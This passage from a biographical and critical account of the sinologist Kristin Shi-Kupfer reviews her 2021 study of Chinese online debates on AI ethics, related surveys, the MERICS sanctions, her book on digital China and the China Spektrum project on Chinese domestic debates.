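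Mao and Shi-Kupfer were cautiously hopeful about global dialogue. The WeChat authors knew the European and American debates well and wrote a great deal about privacy and bias, which affect individuals, although other observers had expected Chinese AI principles to put social responsibility and community before individual rights. Mao and Shi-Kupfer thought that agreement on what values such as privacy and security mean in practice might be possible, and that contact between societies was worth keeping up even when governments disagreed. They also noticed that few people on either platform called for international cooperation, and said this needed more research.

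Mao and Shi-Kupfer also argued that the state and Chinese companies could not develop AI without addressing such concerns. They cited Beijing's investigations of Alibaba and Tencent and the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021. The timing is consistent with their argument but does not show that online worries caused either measure. Beijing had its own reasons to rein in companies that had become very powerful. Mao and Shi-Kupfer noted that none of this limited the government's own use of AI.

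### Problems with the design

Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledged that Sogou and Baidu determined which posts they saw, and that nobody outside those companies knows how they ranked them. They searched from a new Sogou account and without a Zhihu login to avoid personalised results, but this could not make the results complete. Even an academic database can return different results over time. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, searched China's main journal database for the same subject and got 328 results in January 2021, 332 in July and many more a year after the first search.

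The search terms caused a different problem, because people who are angry about a shopping app's prices or a camera in a classroom, or who joke about AI, may not use the word "ethics". *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, presents a popular 2021 piece by a humour blogger with over 30 million Weibo followers. The piece makes fun of AI failures with a pun on the Chinese word for intelligence. A search for "AI ethics" would probably miss jokes like this, although they may reach far more people than a philosophy paper.

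Mao and Shi-Kupfer discussed censorship in their introduction but should also have included it in their list of limitations. For the 2017 study, Shi-Kupfer and her colleagues had obtained some deleted Weibo posts. The 2021 study had no such posts for comparison, so nobody can tell which arguments censors had removed or writers had avoided.

Most of the WeChat examples of biased AI came from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software, which favoured men, and Google's labelling of dark-skinned people as apes. The only Chinese examples were commercial platforms that charged customers different prices. In 2019 Shi-Kupfer had called Xinjiang the worst case of such technology, but it does not appear among the cases that she and Mao describe.

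Censorship is only one possible reason. These writers also read a lot of English-language research, which is full of American scandals. Zhu found the same pattern in 262 Chinese journal articles, where Google was the most frequent example (41 articles), followed by Facebook (32) and Microsoft (21). Price discrimination was again the main domestic complaint. Du Junfei's story about the bank was a Chinese example, and it stayed online. My best reading is that Chinese writers could criticise companies and clumsy services, but criticising the police or the Party was much riskier.

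The check on the coding was weak. Mao and Shi-Kupfer both coded the same 20 random items from each platform, compared their results and reached agreement, but they do not report how often they had agreed before the discussion. For comparison, *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) reports a check on 300 reviews of AI apps, using kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for whether a review was positive or negative, but only 0.54 for its theme. Themes are harder to code consistently, and many of Mao and Shi-Kupfer's results are about themes.

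After the check, Mao and Shi-Kupfer coded the data from the two platforms "respectively", which suggests that each took one platform, though they do not say so explicitly. If they did split the work this way, part of any difference between WeChat and Zhihu could come from how each of them coded. This matters for small gaps and for judgement calls such as "neutral" or "mainly risks", but it could hardly explain why privacy made up 16.5 percent of the concerns on one platform and 2.9 percent on the other.

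The Zhihu sample is also effectively smaller than its post count, because three answers to a question about robots and jobs will probably all be about jobs. Labour was the subject of 16.4 percent of the Zhihu posts, or about 61 answers, which could have come from little more than 20 questions.

### The other WeChat study

Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same platform. Their paper, *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, compared WeChat with the website of the *People's Daily*, using 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. They found the two surprisingly similar, though they had assumed that WeChat authors would challenge the official view. Companies and political actors dominated both, and the discussion was mostly about AI's economic potential and strongly positive, with little criticism.

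Both studies can be right because they sampled different kinds of articles. Zeng and colleagues collected articles about AI in general, many of which covered product launches, investments and government plans. Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected articles about AI ethics, a subject people seldom write about unless they see a possible problem. They also removed factual news and advertisements for events, where an upbeat tone is most likely. Their study period was also two years longer and included a wave of academic papers on medical AI in 2020.

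Even if all 395 WeChat articles had been in Zeng and colleagues' larger collection, they would have made up about 0.3 percent of it. A few hundred authors can therefore have a lively argument without changing the average tone of a collection dominated by cheerful business news. Zeng and colleagues have better evidence of what most WeChat readers saw about AI in those years, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer better show which criticisms educated people could make in public and how they made them.

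### After ChatGPT and DeepSeek

All of these posts date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. The chatbots they mentioned were usually Microsoft's Tay, which had posted racist comments, or Microsoft's Chinese-language bot, Little Ice.

Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, used software to identify topics and emotions in 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with the rules. Ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a creative work. The gap between institutions and ordinary users resembles the one between WeChat and Zhihu in 2021, but many of the worries had become more practical, as one would expect once students and illustrators had used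 the technology themselves.

Zhang also reports that posts about existential threats or injustice received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with policy. Accounts with a Gold V, Weibo's badge for influential individuals, averaged 118 likes per post, while those with a Blue V, its badge for organisations, averaged 16, which is also a ratio of 7.3. So the critical posts may have been popular as much because of who wrote them as because of their content.

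The #AICheating hashtag campaign drew 2.3 billion views, and Zhang says it contributed to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024. As with the 2021 claims about the privacy law, this influence is plausible but hard to prove, since education officials had their own reasons to worry about cheating. Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared technology communities with ordinary Weibo users in *The Absence of ChatGPT's Presence* and found enthusiasm mixed with ethical and legal concerns. They also found discussion of how to get around the restrictions on foreign AI models, a topic that hardly comes up in research on such communities elsewhere.

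Opinion surveys show much more optimism about AI. In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Of these, 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85.3 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, over 85 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45 percent of Americans.

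Mao and Shi-Kupfer wrote that the anxiety they found contradicted the common view of the Chinese public as positive about digital technology. Their sample cannot support that claim, because a search for "AI ethics" tends to find people who are worried. But the polls may not measure enthusiasm well either. The 2026 Asterisk essay *China's Last Bus* links Chinese attitudes toward AI to the 1990s, when more than 24 million state workers lost their jobs and the survivors learned to take every new opportunity in case it was the last. Someone with that outlook may call AI beneficial because ignoring it seems too dangerous. The essay cites figures of 95 percent willing to accept AI and 49 percent expecting it to replace jobs.

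Mao and Shi-Kupfer had similarly suggested in 2021 that the apparent acceptance of technology in China might come from beliefs about how to cope with change and competition. They based this on about 15 posts by Zhihu users who told everyone to keep learning.

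## The Trier professorship, the book on digital China and the tracking of Chinese debates

Shi-Kupfer left the staff of MERICS in September 2020, and her professorship at Trier probably began that autumn. Neither institution's profile of her gives an exact starting date, but she held the chair by November 2021, when the AI ethics study appeared.

The University of Trier divides its sinology between two professors. According to its *Research* page, Christian Soffel covers intellectual and cultural history, and Shi-Kupfer covers the state, culture and society of modern China, with a focus on digital media. She is also managing director of the university's China Institute. The institute's members connect research on China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Chinese diaspora across departments and present it to schools, companies and politicians, according to the university's *Introduction of the Institute*.

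Some of her other roles are harder to date:

| Role | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Professor of sinology at Trier | MERICS podcast, 19 December 2025 |
| Joint lead of the China Spektrum project | Report of February 2025 |
| Senior Associate Fellow of MERICS | Undated MERICS profile |
| Managing director of Trier's China Institute | Undated institute page |
| Member of the Just Peace working group of Justitia et Pax, a German Catholic commission | Trier profile with no entry later than November 2022 |
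| Member of the Sino-German group on digital business models (since 2019) | The same Trier profile, and the undated MERICS one |

The last two may have ended since then.

She has also done some work on how humanities scholars organise data. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists her as an author of a 2025 conference paper from LODinG, a Trier project on linked open data (datasets in a shared format that allows them to be linked to each other). The paper is about controlled vocabularies, the agreed lists of terms that such datasets need.

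### The sanctions of March 2021

On 22 March 2021 the European Union imposed sanctions on Chinese individuals and one organisation over human rights in Xinjiang. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) responded by sanctioning ten people and four institutions, including MERICS, and accused them of harming China's sovereignty and spreading "lies and disinformation". It barred "the individuals concerned and their families" from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and associated institutions from doing business with China. MERICS rejected the allegations and said it would continue its research.

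The ministry did not say what sanctioning a whole institute meant for its staff. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) reported that the institute's scholars could no longer visit China. Shi-Kupfer was not among the ten people named and had left the staff six months earlier. Nothing on the public record establishes whether the ban covers her as an associate fellow, or whether she has tried to travel to China since. By May 2025 China had lifted its sanctions on four members of the European Parliament but not on MERICS, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025).

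### Digit@l China

In February 2023 the German publisher C.H. Beck published her 144-page book *Digit@l China: Surveillance Dictatorship and Technological Avant-garde*. The publisher's English summary on Rightsdesk outlines its argument. Private technology companies grew quickly from the 1990s with state support, first by adapting foreign products and business models and then by developing their own. Millions of Chinese people enjoyed the new forums, games and blogs, and few listened to warnings about how the state might misuse their data. Around the time of the 2008 Olympics the leadership began to restrict data flows across the border, blocked Twitter and Facebook, and invested systematically in Chinese technology. All of this sped up under Xi and as the rivalry with the United States grew.

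This start is earlier and more gradual than the 2009 turning point Shi-Kupfer had given Meili, and it better fits her own reporting from Beijing.

The book also portrays engineers, software developers, activists, civil rights campaigners, bloggers and hackers. The publisher calls it the first comprehensive study of these groups, which is a large claim for a 144-page book that also covers the companies and the state. Independent reviews are hard to find, so for now the publisher is the only source for this claim.

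### How much users and companies can push back

A more recent book puts more weight on influence from below. Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, interviewed Daniela Stockmann, who had helped with the 2017 MERICS survey, and Ting Luo of the University of Birmingham about their *Governing Digital China*. Stockmann and Luo call the Chinese system "popular corporatism". Luo compared it to a car with the government in the driver's seat and companies and citizens as passengers who give directions. Companies can bargain because they have data and expertise that officials lack, and citizens have some influence because they can take their attention and data elsewhere.

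Stockmann gave the example of a provincial government that wants to advertise the Party's achievements online and asks Weibo or Tencent how to do it. The company's staff then shape the campaign through their advice. Luo described a similar partnership in AI, where the state is setting up investment funds and choosing which companies to back, as it did with internet companies a decade ago.

To study users, Stockmann and Luo ran a nationally representative survey with face-to-face interviews. They found that the average Chinese internet user would prefer less censorship and takes steps to protect their privacy. When a platform becomes too controlled, some users look for a less censored one, and companies sometimes anticipate this and adjust. The threat of leaving works best where users have alternatives. There are plenty of video and social media sites, but Alibaba's only major rival in payments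 is Tencent, and Stockmann said 99 percent of internet users are on WeChat.

The two books are more alike than their titles suggest. In 2019, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had already described companies that kept their data from the state, and Stockmann and Luo never doubt that the state is in charge. If the books disagree, it is about what influence from below leads to. According to the publisher, Shi-Kupfer asks whether the new technologies could help make China more democratic. Stockmann and Luo argue that pure command and control could not deliver both a thriving digital economy and political stability. If they are right, a government that listens to users may last longer because of it. Users who move to a less censored app can talk more freely, but they gain no new rights.

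Stockmann and Luo's survey is good evidence about ordinary users, but they collected their data only up to the Covid pandemic. Stockmann told Hendrix that nobody could run such a survey in China now. The surveys that remain are mostly online and cannot include political questions.

### China Spektrum

Shi-Kupfer's main research project at Trier is China Spektrum (also written China Spectrum), a joint project of Trier's China Institute and MERICS. Its researchers follow debates inside China through what people there publish, which requires neither a visa nor a polling company. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democratic Party, funds the project. According to the University of Trier's *China Spectrum* page, the first phase ran from January 2022 to December 2023 and the second from April 2024 to 31 December 2025. Shi-Kupfer is managing editor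 and Wutao Wen is project manager at Trier.

The team continuously reads Chinese academic publications, media and social media posts, looking for debates about visions of China's future, its digital transformation and its role in the world. The researchers set out the competing positions and compare them with the official line. They wrote in German at first, but switched to English as foreign demand grew. Besides the main reports, they have published shorter "readers" with extracts on subjects such as "runology" (the study of how to leave China) and officials' manipulation of Covid health apps.

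| Report | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Russia's war in Ukraine; individual rights in a crisis; the business journalist Wu Xiaobo |
| January 2023 | Chancellor Olaf Scholz's visit to Beijing; the state's role in the economy; doubts about the digital currency |
| June 2023 | China's Global Security Initiative; ChatGPT; equal treatment of children born outside marriage |
| December 2023 | Pensions for people without steady jobs; the app Xiaohongshu as a link to Taiwan; an online ranking of countries |
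| February 2025 | Online platforms, censorship and the debates of 2024 |
| November 2025 | Price wars, cultural exports and news about the United States |

The two most recent reports explain how the team collected news headlines, but not how it chose the debates or the posts it quotes. The 2017 and 2021 studies, by contrast, used coded samples. Readers of China Spektrum get fuller arguments sooner, but have to trust the team's judgement about which ones matter.

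### The debates of 2024

*China's fragile online spaces for debate* (Drinhausen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) begins with a map of eleven platforms. One axis runs from knowledge to entertainment, and the other from social contact to news. Serious discussion tends to happen on the smaller platforms. Zhihu, where people argue at length, has 81 million monthly users and the book and film site Douban about 60 million, while Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has over 1.1 billion. The main exception is WeChat, with 1.3 billion.

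They then list ten new laws, rules and campaigns from 2024. In July the authorities proposed a national internet ID, voluntary at first, for logging in to all online services. Professors at Tsinghua and Peking universities objected that it would gather too much information in one place and might later become compulsory, but censors removed their articles. In October the authorities began a campaign against the puns and sound-alike words that people use to get around censors.

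The economy was a particularly sensitive subject. In December 2024, speeches by two brokerage economists, Gao Shanwen and Fu Peng, about the bleak job market went viral, and censors quickly deleted them. The authorities also investigated Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, for comments in private WeChat groups.

Drinhausen and colleagues argue that censorship shows which problems worry the leadership. That is reasonable for the job market, where the official message was one of confidence. But censors delete posts for many reasons, some petty. In 2025 Weibo suspended a user for a week for joking about why women in the Chinese army wear make-up and men do not. A long run of deletions on the same subject is much better evidence of high-level worry than a single deletion, which is weak evidence.

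Sometimes officials censored a complaint and also acted on it. Chinese media and forum users exposed local governments that were short of money and were fining small private companies to raise it. Censors removed some of the criticism, but Beijing also offered debt relief and banned "profit-driven inspections". This looks like the feedback that Stockmann and Luo describe, although a government trying to revive a weak economy had enough reason to stop the fines even without the criticism.

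In the pension debate, people's arguments revealed different reasons for opposition that a poll might have recorded only as "against". When lawmakers raised the retirement age for the first time in over 70 years, older workers feared that unemployed young people would push them out before they could claim a pension, while younger people feared that older workers would stay on and block their way into jobs.

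Another case comes from Kaifeng, where Shi-Kupfer had once studied. In the autumn of 2024 a few students from nearby Zhengzhou started cycling there at night, and the rides grew to more than 100,000 people. Local officials first welcomed the tourism, but then blocked cycle lanes, disabled shared bikes based on their location and made students get passes to leave campus, although nobody was protesting. Drinhausen and colleagues attributed the reaction to a fear of large gatherings, since officials still remembered the "White Paper" protests against Covid restrictions in 2022. MERICS had suspected the same fear in 2017.

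Much of this is second-hand. Outside the note on method, Drinhausen and colleagues cite 14 sources, 12 of them English-language news articles from outlets such as the BBC, the *Guardian* and China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese texts. The survey of the year is useful and well chosen, but foreign reporters had already picked out many of these stories, and they tend to pick ones about censorship and discontent.

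### Price wars, Labubu and Temu

Alexander Davey, Christina Sadeler, Shi-Kupfer and Wen published the next report, *China's domestic debates under the shadow of geopolitics*, with MERICS on 12 November 2025. It examines how people in China see their country at a time of trade conflict with the United States.

The first debate is about "involution", a word young Chinese popularised in 2020 for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. In July 2024 the Party leadership applied it to industry, where companies were cutting prices until nobody made money and local governments were all subsidising electric cars, solar panels and batteries.

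Economists disagreed about whom to restrain. Liu Yuanchun of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics wanted the government to take the lead, and pointed to the American "codes of fair competition" of the 1930s, which had fixed prices and wages. Yang Ruilong of Renmin University blamed local officials for interfering in which companies entered or left a market. He thought price competition dealt with overcapacity better than the old method of government intervention. Huang Shaoqin wanted local governments to rely on property taxes, so that they would gain from a good business climate instead of from more factories. He also wanted Beijing to review all their administrative approvals, and the four authors rightly wondered how that fitted with his faith in markets.

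This is a real debate with large sums of money at stake. The Party opened it, and the authors noticed that experts seemed to have more room to argue once the official campaign had begun. The experts were debating how to reach a goal the leadership had already set, which gave them protection that the economists who described the job market in 2024 did not have.

The second debate is about cultural exports such as Labubu, a toothy toy whose product line brought its maker, Pop Mart, over 669 million dollars in the first half of 2025. The authors conclude that Chinese commentators credit such successes to the market and to creative people more than to state campaigns. One Weibo user called official propaganda aimed at foreigners "in essence internal propaganda". The shopping platform Temu, by contrast, embarrassed people, and one Zhihu user complained that its "low-quality, low-priced junk" was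 ruining the reputation of Chinese goods.

The authors cite only six posts for the whole debate, three on cultural exports and three on Temu. Five of the six date from 2024, before the Labubu sales that the authors describe. Six posts cannot support the statement that "commentators agree", and someone looking for praise of state support would probably have found six examples of that too.

### Counting headlines on Toutiao

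Both reports also include a count based on each day's top ten headlines on Toutiao, China's largest news aggregator. For the first report, the team collected 1,260 headlines between 28 July and 1 December 2024. They used OpenAI's software to identify the countries in each headline and label its tone positive, neutral or negative, then checked the results by hand, but they do not report how often the software was wrong.

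Each headline got one label, which applied to every country in it. If the software labelled "Ukrainian Troops Enter Russian Territory, Russia Vows Tough Retaliation" negative, for example, that counted equally against Ukraine and Russia, although a Chinese reader would hardly blame them equally. So the team's finding that Toutiao treats Russia as a dependable ally and Ukraine as a pawn of the West must come mainly from reading the headlines. The examples support this finding fairly well. Several present Russian aircraft, trade and diplomacy in a friendly light, while Ukraine mostly appears as an aggressor or as asking the West for help.

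In the November report, the United States' share of mentions among the ten most-mentioned foreign countries and regions rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 42.7 percent in 2025. In 2024 it had 80 of the 296 mentions, and at most about 6 percent of the 1,260 top headlines were about it. The periods also differ. The second runs from 1 January to 15 August 2025 and includes the Los Angeles fires, Donald Trump's return to office and the new tariffs, so American news probably took up more space in many countries that year.

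Davey, Sadeler, Shi-Kupfer and Wen also looked for recurring themes in the American stories, and found disorder at home, ridiculous leaders and fading influence abroad. One headline reported that Joe Biden seemed to have fallen asleep at Jimmy Carter's funeral. They call this an intentional narrative of decline. Given how closely the Party supervises news platforms, they may well be right. But the headlines came from Toutiao's "hot ranking", and people everywhere click on stories about fires and embarrassing moments for politicians. Repeating the count on a news app in another country would help show how much of the pattern comes from propaganda and how much from readers' ordinary tastes.

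Headlines also cannot show what readers believe. In the December 2023 report, the team found pride in China alongside admiration for the United States, and Drinhausen and colleagues still saw that admiration online in early 2025.

### Public commentary since 2020

Shi-Kupfer's appearances in the German media have mostly followed the news. In May 2021 she and Soffel published "The End of Naivety", an article on how China challenges the West, in a special issue of the foreign policy magazine *Internationale Politik*. The University of Trier also lists three broadcasts on consecutive days in early August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The last, on the radio station WDR 5, discussed whether the visit had been worth it. That November she wrote in *Internationale Politik* about "lying flat", the refusal of some young Chinese to compete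 for success.

Her more recent appearances draw on China Spektrum. In early 2025 she discussed China's social media with Drinhausen in the MERICS podcast episode "Controlled Diversity", and in another episode she talked about how people in China had followed the German election of 23 February. That summer she gave an online lecture for the University of Jena, *Chinese-Language Online Discourses between Nationalism and Dissent*. On 19 December she and Davey discussed the November report in MERICS's *Domestic debates on China’s global impact, with Alexander Davey and Kristin Shi-Kupfer*.

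MERICS has continued to publish on Chinese debates since the project's second phase ended. The two newest items in its *China Debates* are from June 2026. Davey wrote one, on experts who want Beijing to remove barriers between China's regional markets, and Yurii Poita wrote the other, on Russian propaganda in Chinese discussions of Ukraine. Shi-Kupfer is not an author of either.

She has said little in public about Chinese AI since the 2021 study, and there is no sign of a longer statement in her own name from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a short passage in the November 2025 report, where she and her co-authors wrote that Chinese internet users were proud that DeepSeek, a private company, had impressed the world with its language model in January 2025, and that some were surprised by the praise. They added that the system behind such breakthroughs also relies on heavy censorship, which can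 stifle creativity.
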